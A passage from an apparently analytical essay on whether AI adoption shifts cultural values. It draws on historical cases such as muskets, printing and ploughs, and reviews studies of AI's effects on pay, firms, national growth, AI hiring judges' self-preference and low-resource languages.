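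Rawiri Taonui, reviewing Ballara's *Taua* in New Zealand Books, praises the book but suggests that she underrates what muskets did when only one side had them. This objection seems right, because Ballara's evidence explains why people fought but not why Ngāpuhi won so often for seven years and then stopped winning. The high price Māori were willing to pay for muskets also suggests they thought the guns made a difference.

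The wars changed who lived where. Some iwi lost their land for good, and Ngāti Toa moved from Kāwhia to the Kapiti coast, partly to get better access to muskets. But even a large advantage can't select among values that everybody shares. The winners and losers spoke the same language and had largely the same customs, so the victories did little to spread one set of values at the expense of another.

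The Moriori people of Rēkohu, also known as the Chatham Islands, had renounced war. Their ancestors were Polynesian farmers who returned to hunting and gathering because their crops would not grow there. In 1835 two Māori iwi from mainland New Zealand, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded the islands and killed or enslaved many of the inhabitants. The invasion devastated a society whose peaceful values had lasted while no armed enemy could reach it, though Moriori descendants live on the islands today.

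### Printers and Protestants

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press. Martin Luther circulated his criticisms of the Catholic Church in 1517, and within a few decades much of northern Europe was Protestant. Historians have long disputed whether printing was responsible. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin called the idea that the press produced the Reformation "ridiculous" in their classic history of the book.

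Across Europe, cities with a printing press were slightly less likely to become Protestant than cities without one. But printers favoured large cities, which were less likely to convert for other reasons. Among German-speaking cities, however, 70% of the leading printing centres of the 1470s had become Protestant by 1530, compared with about a third of all cities.

Rubin (2011), in *Printing and Protestants*, used each city's distance from Mainz to separate the effect of printing from that of wealth or literacy. Printing spread from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early. Rubin assumed that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing, once he had accounted for factors such as country, city size and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reformers Luther and Zwingli were based. He could then estimate the effect of printing from the part of its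 spread that distance from Mainz predicts, a method known as instrumental variables.

An earlier version of *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) found that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The published version gives at least 29 points for 1600. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) used a similar method and found 33 points for 1530 and 36 for 1600, so it is unclear whether the effect faded. It also found that towns with a public mechanical clock were 34 to 40 points more likely to get a press. Clockmakers had the metalworking skills that printing needed, so a lead in one technology made a lead in the next more likely.

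These estimates depend heavily on the assumption about Mainz. When Rubin held only city size and political independence constant, the effect of a press was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Mainz was surrounded by small, half-independent territories whose rulers could defy the Pope more easily than subjects of the French king could, so distance from Mainz may partly measure political freedom. Rubin's controls for country and region reduce this problem but may not remove it.

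The printing press was not a particularly Protestant technology. Pettegree points out in *Print and the Reformation* that the Catholic Church was the printers' most reliable customer for the first seventy years. It ordered prayer books, sermons and thousands of indulgence certificates, which the faithful received in return for donations. Several printers who worked on the indulgence campaign of 1515 were printing for Luther four years later. Venice, Paris, Rome and Cologne were all among Europe's ten largest printing centres before 1500, and all remained Catholic.

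Pettegree gives much of the credit to Luther's skill as an author. Luther wrote short pamphlets, many of them in German, which a printer in another city could reset and sell within two days. Wittenberg's printers produced 123 books between 1502 and 1516, and at least 2,721 between 1517 and 1546. Luther wrote a third of those later books.

Dittmar and Seabold, in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, also found more Protestant printing in German-speaking cities where more printing firms were competing in 1517. In an article for the LSE, they report that book prices fell by 25% when another printer entered a city's market, and that printers also competed by offering different kinds of books. Competition could simply have been a sign of a lively, open-minded city. In *New media and competition*, they tested this using printers' deaths, which changed the amount of competition by chance,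 and the relationship between competition and content held up.

Printing spread a set of beliefs without making printers the dominant group in Europe. It worked mainly by changing what people believed, which in the terms of the Price equation is transmission rather than selection. Neither the earliest adopters nor the people who paid for most of the early output gained the most from the technology. If AI models work like printing presses, the values of their heaviest users may matter much less than whose ideas the models carry and how many firms compete to supply the models.

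### Ploughs and women's work

A technology can also change its users' values directly, whether or not they gain influence. In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup suggested that ploughs had changed beliefs about women's work. Where people farmed with hoes and digging sticks, women did much of the fieldwork. Ploughing needs more upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after small children, so in plough societies men did more of the farming, women worked more at home, and people came to see this as natural.

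In 2013, Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn took records of how more than a thousand ethnic groups had traditionally farmed, and used language to match these groups to present-day populations. They found that fewer women now have jobs, run firms or hold political office where people's ancestors used ploughs.

The cause could run the other way, since societies that already kept women at home may have found the plough more appealing. Alesina and his colleagues therefore compared places suited to wheat and barley, which benefit from ploughing, with places suited to crops such as millet, which benefit less. The results were similar. They also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who live under the same laws and in the same job markets. Those whose ancestors came from plough societies had less equal views about men and women. Parents had evidently passed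 on the norm even where hardly anyone ploughed any more.

The plough may not have been the cause of unequal gender roles. In 2015 Casper Worm Hansen and colleagues found that societies with a longer history of agriculture have less equal gender roles today. They suggest that growing cereals led to larger families and more food preparation, which kept women at home with or without a plough. Wheat and barley have been grown for a very long time, so the two explanations are difficult to separate, but in both of them people's daily work changed their values.

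The plough changed what its adopters' descendants thought about women in politics, without anyone having to admire plough farmers or lose land to them. The people who took up the plough probably didn't intend this effect. AI could also change values by changing who does which work, even among people who never adopt an opinion from a chatbot.

### Borrowers and conquerors

Meiji Japan (1868–1912) shows how much technology a country can import without adopting the culture it comes from. A slogan of the time was "Japanese spirit, Western techniques". American warships had arrived in 1853 and pressed Japan to open its ports. The Meiji government built railways, introduced conscription and hired foreign engineers and teachers, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

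The Japanese kept their language, and very few became Christians. But Japan's culture changed. The government abolished the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, and adopted a constitution in 1889 that drew heavily on Prussia's. Some of the "Japanese spirit" was also new, since officials promoted the worship of the emperor in a form that earlier generations would not have recognised. Japan copied the institutions that seemed necessary for a modern army and economy, and changed much less in parts of life that seemed to have little to do with either.

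Victory doesn't always spread the victor's culture. The Manchus began conquering China in 1644 and ruled it until 1912. Millions of people in China still identify as Manchu, but only a handful are native speakers of Manchu. The Manchus were a small minority, and they governed through Chinese officials who already had a written language and an examination system.

Military success is a poor guide to which language will survive, but a small group of conquerors can sometimes impose its own. Diamond and Bellwood cite estimates that modern Hungarians owe only about 10% of their genes to the Magyars who brought the Hungarian language, and people in Turkey about 30% to Turkish conquerors. These estimates predate most ancient-DNA work, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

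### Does competition leave any choice?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism. The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a limited version in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. He argues that military and economic competition restricts which combinations of technology and social organisation can last. Societies may try many arrangements, but those that leave them poor or defenceless tend to disappear, either because a rival wins or because people see the danger and copy the rival first. He calls this military–economic adaptationism.

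Whether Dafoe's argument holds depends mainly on the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one town for ten years will see people argue about a machine, alter it and sometimes refuse it, while someone who compares many societies over centuries may see nearly all of them end up with it. Dafoe concludes that both can be right. The argument also applies only where societies face real competition, because a society that no rival can reach may keep an arrangement that would fail elsewhere.

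The Musket Wars fit Dafoe's argument well. Māori had their own reasons for fighting, as Ballara says, and they decided how to use the new weapon. But an iwi that chose not to buy muskets risked slavery or exile, so within about fifteen years almost all had them. The fate of the Moriori fits Dafoe's condition about competition. Meiji Japan also supports his argument, since its leaders changed the army, taxes and schools for fear of sharing the fate of other Asian countries.

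Farming fits Dafoe's account only on the longest timescale, because farmers took thousands of years to displace or absorb foragers across most of the world, and people went back to foraging where crops failed. Printing is harder for the account to explain. Competition helps to explain why presses spread, but not which religion people chose, because Catholic and Protestant states both used presses and both survived. The plough norm, that women should work in the home, is harder still to explain through competition, because it has lasted in rich economies where employers could benefit from hiring more women.

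Dafoe's argument therefore applies more to armies, taxes and tools than to culture as a whole. Competition may force countries to use AI in weapons or offices without much effect on what language people speak at home or how they bury their dead. Competition would put more pressure on a value that stopped people from using AI or made them much worse at using it.

### When a lead lasts long enough

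How much a lead changes the balance between cultures depends on its size and how long it lasts. Suppose one group's population grows 0.1% a year faster than its neighbours'. Relative to them, it will have grown by only 0.7% after seven years, but twentyfold after 3,000. To grow twentyfold relative to them in seven years, it would have to outgrow them by 53% a year. Farmers kept their lead for thousands of years, partly because farming took a long time to learn and needed suitable land, seeds and animals. Ngāpuhi had a very large advantage, but their rivals could soon buy the same guns from visiting ships.

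Catching up is easiest when people can buy or copy a technology without the culture that produced it. A musket's owner needed gunpowder, lead and somebody to repair it, but didn't have to speak English or become a Christian. The Japanese could likewise buy locomotives and hire engineers. Even a large and lasting lead would not have spread the makers' values very far if buyers could use the technology without adopting those values.

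Values spread further when something tied them to the technology. Bantu-speaking farmers brought their language because they moved and raised children in the new place. Japan's leaders adopted conscription and mass schooling because they thought modern weapons required them. The plough norm came from the work of ploughing, so a society that copied the plough could acquire the norm without meeting the people who had it first.

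## Whether people and countries that use AI are gaining an advantage

AI can shift the balance between cultures, as farming did, only if its users gain an advantage over everyone else. Experiments show that AI makes people faster at many tasks. It is much less clear that its users earn more, that their employers make more profit, or that countries with high adoption grow faster.

### Workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more customer problems per hour, and inexperienced agents gained the most. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and the quality of their work was 18% higher.

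Working faster with AI doesn't necessarily raise a worker's pay. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested whether it does. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. They matched the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how earnings changed for users and non-users after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Because they compared changes in earnings, the result isn't biased if chatbot users were already better paid.

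Two years after the launch, using chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings, hours or wages. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains.

One reason may be that 85% of users spent the time they saved on other work tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks. Their employers may have kept the gain, but Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check this because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022.

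The study compares users with non-users, so it can't show whether AI has made Danes in general richer or poorer. But this is the right comparison for cultural selection, because an equal gain for everyone would give no culture an advantage over the others. In the earlier example of two equal groups, an advantage of 2% instead of 10% would raise the average share of people holding the adopters' value from 50% to only 50.2%.

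Chatbots may benefit workers more by helping them change jobs than by getting them a raise. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, by roughly 4 in every 100. The new jobs were often in IT support or office work, which don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Some of them would probably have switched anyway, and people often change jobs because the new one pays more. But if, for illustration, chatbots caused the whole difference in switching and each extra switcher gained the full 12 points, average earnings among users would rise by about 0.5%, which is too little for the study to detect.

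The Danish results may already be out of date. The pay records stop in December 2024, before the rapid growth in AI agents on GitHub. Most workers also did not use chatbots daily. The share who did was 7% at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots and 28% where employers encouraged them, paid for them and trained people to use them. Someone who depends on AI for half of her output could have a much larger advantage than the average Danish user had in 2024.

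### Firms

Companies report a similar gap between speed and money. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, even though the share of organisations using AI on a large scale had risen from 38% to 44%. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of profits and called its effect significant.

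These answers are opinions, mostly from senior managers, and managers can't observe what their profits would have been without AI. People can also misjudge their own productivity. In early 2025 the research group METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they thought AI had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have got better at estimating how much time they save.

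Profits can also stay flat when AI works well. If one accountancy firm learns to prepare tax returns in half the time, it can take on more clients or keep the savings as profit. Once all its rivals have done the same, competition lowers prices and the benefit goes to clients, including those who don't use AI themselves. A firm's advantage may therefore last only as long as its rivals are slower to adopt AI.

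A link between AI use and success can easily be misleading. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish firms that encourage chatbot use were already somewhat more productive than others. When they compared changes over time, workplaces that encouraged chatbots had neither hired more people nor paid out more in wages, so they had no additional employees to pass their habits on to.

If firms gain from AI, the gains may go mainly to large ones. In the McKinsey survey, 54% of respondents from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue reported large-scale use of AI, compared with a third of those from smaller organisations. Between 2025 and 2026, the share using AI agents on a large scale rose from 27% to 40% at the larger companies and stayed at 22% at the smaller ones. If large firms do gain the most, AI might spread the habits of large corporations more than those of any particular nation.

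### Countries

AI could make people substantially more productive in a similar share of jobs in developing economies (16.2%) and high-income countries (18.7%), according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The share of jobs at risk of automation differs much more, at 4.5% in developing economies and 14.2% in high-income countries. Automation hurts the workers it replaces but can raise a country's output, so it is hard to say which group of countries this difference favours.

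In most forecasts, rich countries gain more from AI than poor ones. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, built a model of the world economy for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In the model, AI's effect on a country's growth depends on how much of its economy consists of work that AI can do, how well prepared it is to use AI, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. They estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap, but Cerutti and colleagues think they are unlikely to close it.

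*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a similar conclusion about the short run. Industries that rely on knowledge and skilled workers gain the most from AI, and poorer countries have fewer such industries.

These are forecasts, and small changes in their assumptions make a big difference to the results. Suppose AI can help with 40% of a country's work, firms use it for half of that work, and it makes the work 20% cheaper. The total saving is 4%. If firms instead use AI for only a quarter of the work it can help with, and it makes that work 10% cheaper, the saving is 1%. Kose and Stamm (2026), in *Global Economic Prospects*, say such assumptions explain much of the wide disagreement among published estimates. They also note that most studies cover the United States and other advanced economies,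 so the estimates for poor countries rest on less research.

The World Bank is more hopeful. It says that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, mostly by giving them cheap access to expertise they lack, such as medical diagnosis and advice for farmers. But its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that AI's effect on growth will be slow to appear in countries without reliable infrastructure, good schools, strong institutions and data in local languages. Rich countries already have most of these things, so AI may add to their existing advantages.

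### Using AI and owning it

Some countries are already growing faster because of AI, but the growth comes from selling the hardware. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the leading exporters of AI hardware, beat the IMF's growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). The rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, partly because of a war. Because of booming computer chip exports, South Korea's economy grew at an annual rate of 7.5%, compared with the IMF's forecast of 1.8%.

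One quarter is a short period, and a country that beats its forecast may not have grown faster than it would have without AI. Still, Thailand was among the four winners even though its adoption rate is below the world average. The countries with the highest adoption rates don't generally build the most advanced models. The Russian news site InoSMI (2026), summarising a Microsoft report from November 2025, lists the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway and Ireland as leaders in use with no frontier developers. The United States and China were well behind those four in use but together had 86% of the world's data-centre capacity.

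Poor countries have very little of the world's data-centre capacity. The 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1% of it, the World Bank estimates in a report covered by Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of the capacity, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, and only 5% of its data centres are suitable for AI.

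Ownership matters because part of what users gain from AI goes to the companies that own it. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and saves its user ten hours of work. A bookkeeper in Nairobi whose time is worth $5 an hour saves $50 worth of time, and 40% of that goes to the company that sells the subscription. A bookkeeper in Zurich whose time is worth $50 an hour saves $500 worth, and the company gets 4%. Even if both use AI equally often, the bookkeeper in Nairobi keeps $30 a month and the one in Zurich keeps $480.

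In practice, the gain is split more evenly between sellers and users, because many people use free versions, companies sometimes charge less in poor countries, and competition between model makers lowers prices. The World Bank argues that developing countries can do well with small, cheap models adapted to local needs, without building their own from scratch. That seems right for a clinic or a school. But when a country buys all its AI from abroad, part of the gain still goes to the seller, so the country's adoption rate overstates how much it gains relative to the seller.

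Which values AI could favour also depends on who gains from it. The values of students and office workers in many countries could spread if the gains go to users, but if they go to owners, the shareholders and employees of a few companies benefit, along with the governments that tax them.

### When AI judges people's work

People can benefit from using AI without becoming more productive, because AI models increasingly choose between people and may prefer text that a model wrote. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues showed AI models two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which they would recommend. They used advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Human judges, who didn't know which text was which, chose between the same pairs.

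| What the text described | Writer of the AI text | AI judges who chose the AI text | Human judges who chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

In five of the six comparisons, the AI judges liked the AI text more than people did, so better quality may not fully explain the AI judges' preference. The gap was largest for products. But there were only 13 human judges, six for each kind of text, and they were research assistants rather than real customers. The models are also several generations old.

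Some models tended to choose whichever text came first. GPT-4 picked the first film 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues therefore showed each pair in both orders. A model that always picked the first text would then choose the AI text exactly 50% of the time, so this tendency could make a preference for AI writing look weaker than it is.

They call the likely result a "gate tax", meaning that people would have to pay for AI help with their writing just to avoid being passed over. This would be an unusually direct form of selection, because refusing to use AI would itself put people at a disadvantage.

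Using AI may give job applicants an advantage when a model screens their résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 human-written résumés from before chatbots were common. Models rewrote the opening summary of each résumé, and each model then chose between its own version and the original. After adjusting for differences in writing quality, the larger models favoured their own version by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means the model picked its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times. Models sometimes chose their own version even when human judges thought the original was better.

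Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring rounds in which a model chose four of ten résumés for interviews. Half the résumés had summaries written by people, and half had summaries written by the same model. Across 24 occupations, résumés with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

Employers can reduce the bias by telling the models to ignore who wrote the text, which cut the gap from 79 to 30 points for one model but only from 72 to 60 for another. Taking a majority vote between each model and two small ones cut the gap to between 23 and 30 points for all three models tested. The small models may have helped partly because their choices are almost random, in which case the vote would also make hiring less accurate.

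An important weakness of the main experiment is that the models saw only the summaries, while a real employer also sees qualifications and work history. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested how much this matters. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the judging models saw only the letter, letters by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any model's letters was 0.12 points.

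In the worst case, about 2 of the 25 strong candidates lost their places because they used a small free model while weaker candidates used a better one. Ordinary inconsistency in the scores displaced about as many. Pagan and colleagues found little sign that judges recognised and rewarded particular models. Most of the difference came from measurable features of the writing, above all how closely a letter matched the job advertisement.

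Xu and colleagues argue that the disadvantage falls on people who can't afford a subscription. This is doubtful, because the free models in their study ran on the applicant's own laptop, and somebody without a subscription is more likely to use the free version of a commercial chatbot. They also expect people who write their own letters to do even worse, but they didn't test any human-written letters. The effect of refusing AI could be much smaller than they found when a judge can see the whole application.

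#### Selection on an attitude

AI judges may also favour people who express a particular opinion. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, had a model write several versions of the introduction to each of 566 résumés without changing the qualifications. One version expressed trust in AI, another stressed checking its output and leaving decisions to people, a third described using AI without taking a position, and a fourth didn't mention AI.

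All seven models tested preferred the neutral version to the cautious one, by 16 to 81 percentage points. They also preferred the version that didn't mention AI to the cautious one, by 6 to 62 points. The trusting version had no reliable advantage over the neutral one. GPT-4o preferred the trusting version by 37 points, but Gemini 3 Flash preferred the neutral one by 34.

This is close to what the selection hypothesis requires, because candidates with identical qualifications do better or worse depending on their attitude. But Mao and colleagues found that real differences in qualifications limited the effect. A cautious applicant can also leave her doubts out of her résumé, so employers would see less caution even if applicants were just as cautious as before. Caution would become less common only if people who hide their doubts for long enough stop having them, or if newcomers never hear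 those doubts.

AI judges' preferences may not last long enough to change a culture. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models from GPT-3.5 onwards and found that racial bias in hiring had reversed direction between generations. A preference for AI prose or against sceptics could reverse too. But while a preference lasts, it can affect many people at once. Nearly all of the 500 largest American companies use software from Workday, whose AI screening is the subject of a discrimination lawsuit.

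The advantage of AI writing also shrinks as more people use it. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert's study of Freelancer.com, which found that AI had made written applications nearly useless as evidence of ability, and that the most able workers were hired 19% less often as a result. Applicants who refuse to use AI may still be at a disadvantage, even when polished letters are so common that having one no longer helps.

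### From gains to cultural influence

Higher pay and more job interviews don't spread a culture unless other people copy or join those who get them, or learn from what they produce. This is the fourth link of the chain, and the studies of pay and hiring don't measure it. Humlum and Vestergaard studied what chatbot users earn, but not whether anyone has adopted those users' values.

Companies seem to copy one another's use of AI. In April 2025 the head of the online shopping company Shopify told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation, and within weeks the language-learning company Duolingo announced it would be "AI-first". Duolingo may have been planning this already. Either way, the use of AI spread, and a company can adopt AI without adopting anything else about Shopify.

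Migration is harder to interpret. The United Arab Emirates has the world's highest adoption rate and a population that is nearly nine-tenths foreign, but most of its residents were foreign long before ChatGPT was released. They came for jobs, and many are young adults, who use AI more everywhere. So migration may have raised AI use, rather than AI use attracting migrants. Moving there also hasn't made most of the newcomers culturally Emirati. Few can become citizens, and many Indian families in Dubai send their children to schools that teach the Indian curriculum.

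American AI companies attract researchers from China, India and elsewhere, whose children usually grow up speaking English. This fits the hypothesis better, because the researchers' families join the culture of the place that gained. But there are few such researchers, and they go where companies build models, which is not where the largest share of people use them.

South Korean film and television were succeeding abroad before ChatGPT was released. *Parasite* won the Oscar for best picture in 2020, and *Squid Game* became a global hit in 2021. The country's AI adoption rate has risen quickly, its economy is booming and its music and television are popular around the world, so one could easily credit AI for cultural success that began earlier.

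A fair test would compare changes since 2022 in countries that were similar beforehand. Norway and Denmark are one possible pair, since Norwegians use AI much more. If AI use spreads culture, the number of migrants Norway attracts or its foreign sales of television dramas should have risen relative to Denmark's. Oil prices affect Norway far more than Denmark, so a convincing test would need many such pairs.

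## How AI changes the use and survival of languages

A language survives only if children keep learning it. Almost half of the world's 7,168 living languages are endangered, according to *Language loss and AI*, an essay by the communication charity WACC, citing the Ethnologue database. About 88 million people speak the endangered languages, an average of roughly 25,000 per language. Their decline began long before chatbots, as schools taught in national languages, employers asked for them, and young people moved to cities where hardly anyone spoke their parents' language.

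AI could speed up this decline or slow it. If AI models handle a language badly, its speakers may use AI less and miss whatever advantage it brings, or they may use it in English and so use their own language less. But good machine translation could let them deal with the rest of the world without learning English.

### Adoption in countries with low-resource languages

AI models learn largely from text on the web, and English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) compared 147 economies to see whether this affects AI adoption. The adoption rate in 2025 was 9.9% in countries where a low-resource language is dominant and 21.3% in the others.

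Most of this gap comes from factors other than language. Countries such as Burundi and Cambodia are also poorer than average and have fewer people online. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, Misra and colleagues found a remaining gap of 2.1 percentage points, less than a fifth of the original.

The paper describes this as a shortfall of about 20%, which is slightly misleading. Average adoption in the low-resource countries was 10.0% in its model, and would be an estimated 12.1% without the language barrier. The 2.1-point difference is 21% of the actual rate but only 17% of the rate these countries would otherwise have had.

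The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points. Three other methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, and for two of them the interval just includes zero. Few countries with a well-resourced language are as poor and as poorly connected as the typical country without one, so Misra and colleagues gave the most weight to the few that are. As a result, their comparison group carries only as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries. Some of the adoption rates are regional averages rather than separate estimates, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

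It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The adjusted gap was 1.2 points in 2024, but a direct test found almost no change between the two years, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.0 points.

Misra and colleagues had an AI model identify each country's dominant language from the CIA World Factbook, and some of the resulting language labels are odd. Chad counts as a high-resource country, presumably because French is an official language there, though most Chadians speak something else at home. Côte d'Ivoire counts as low-resource, even though French is official there too. Random errors would tend to make the gap look smaller than it is, and other country classifications gave similar or larger gaps. But with so few comparable countries, a handful of wrong labels could shift the result in either direction.

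Even if the estimate is right, the direct effect on selection is small. If AI raised each user's influence by 10%, as in the earlier illustrations, a shortfall of 2.1 points would leave these countries about 0.2% behind. Language could have a much larger effect through what people do once they start using AI.

### Which language people use with chatbots

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. The sample included up to 250 regular users from each country. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who mostly wrote in English was generally smaller than the share of the population who knew English, while in Asia and Africa it was larger.

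They then compared how often people used each language with AI models' scores in it on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning. People rarely used languages in which models scored below about 65%, and even Arabic turned up less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that score, use generally rose with performance. The five African languages with scores averaged 41%, and African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

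Some people probably do switch to English because a chatbot is bad at their own language, but Daepp and Slaughter point out that their study can't establish causes, and the pattern has other possible explanations. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, especially in poor ones. A student in Nairobi whose assignment is in English has a good reason to ask about it in English, however good the chatbot's Swahili is. Early users were also probably better educated than their neighbours, and so more likely to know English. The sample also includes similar numbers of users from large and small countries, so a small English-speaking island counts about as much as India, which makes English look more dominant than it was.

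The mix of languages people use with AI has changed since 2024. More than half of active ChatGPT users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest as a share of users since July 2023. Part of the change must come from who uses ChatGPT, since growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* notes. ChatGPT and Copilot also have different users, so comparing their figures doesn't show how many individuals have changed language.

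Many bilingual people choose English when they use AI. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots about whether they are human, most participants whose main language was Hindi said they used AI in English, while Spanish speakers used Spanish. In a survey for *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 95% of Italian chatbot users wrote in Italian, but 52% also used English (57% of graduates and 38% of other users). People often preferred English for work and Italian for personal matters, and they thought English answers were more reliable.

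Linguists call it domain loss when speakers stop using a language in some area of life, such as science or business, even if they still use it elsewhere. An Italian accountant might ask a chatbot about tax rules in English but still speak Italian with her brother. Many endangered languages fell out of use at work and in school before they fell out of use at home, because parents saw less point in passing on a language that was no use for earning a living. Italian is in no danger of this. A language that few people write and that has no schools of its own is more vulnerable, because it is already used in fewer areas of life.

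### How well models handle smaller languages now

If poor performance pushes people towards English, the pressure should ease as models improve. On exam questions in the larger African languages, the best models now score almost as well as they do in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% of its English score in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba on a widely used test of general knowledge. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches only 87.0% in Yoruba. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge needed for teaching young children to read Swahili, the best of 121 models answered 97.8% of the questions correctly.

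Answering an exam question is easier than conveying exactly what somebody meant. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had 53 models translate difficult English sentences into 29 languages and back again, then scored from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning survived. Models often lost track of who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" might come back as "the concerns were dismissed".

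The average score was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Misra and colleagues count Fiji as a high-resource country, presumably because of English. Scores correlated strongly (0.86) with a language's share of web text. Maltese scored about 0.74 despite having very little text online. Burkert and colleagues suggest this is because it is an official language of the European Union, which brings careful translations and steady public investment.

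Newer models do much better in small languages. In the ten languages with the weakest online presence, the average score rose from 0.33 for the earliest models in the study to 0.51 for the latest, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Over the same period, the average for large languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because there was less room to improve.

The choice of model matters much more to speakers of small languages than to English speakers. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical tests, commercial models averaged between 79% and 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no open or specialised medical model averaged more than 60%. Across the middle half of the 14 models, scores spanned 8.5 points in English and 44 in Zulu.

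AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, also work less well in languages other than English. For *LoWAgent*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites, including a shop, a railway booking site and a government portal, and made identical versions in five languages. The agents' tasks included finding a product within a price limit. The table shows how often three of the eight models succeeded.

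| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open) | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |

GPT-6 Luna failed almost twice as often in Amharic as in English. Monjur and colleagues didn't test the companies' strongest models, which would probably do better, but a shopkeeper in Addis Ababa is likely to use a cheap model. If agents bring larger gains than chatbots, those gains will be harder to get in Amharic.

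Small languages can also cost more to use with AI. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that may be a whole word in English but only part of a letter in some scripts. Burkert and colleagues found that the same Khmer text takes about six times as many tokens with one company's system as with another's.

The languages discussed so far are large or official compared with endangered ones. Fijian, for example, is an official language with several hundred thousand speakers. Seke, from northern Nepal, has about 700 speakers and no dictionary, books or agreed writing system, as the linguist Ross Perlin explains in The Dial's *AI Won't Protect Endangered Languages* (2024). Progress on benchmarks doesn't mean much yet for languages like Seke.

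### When people give up a language

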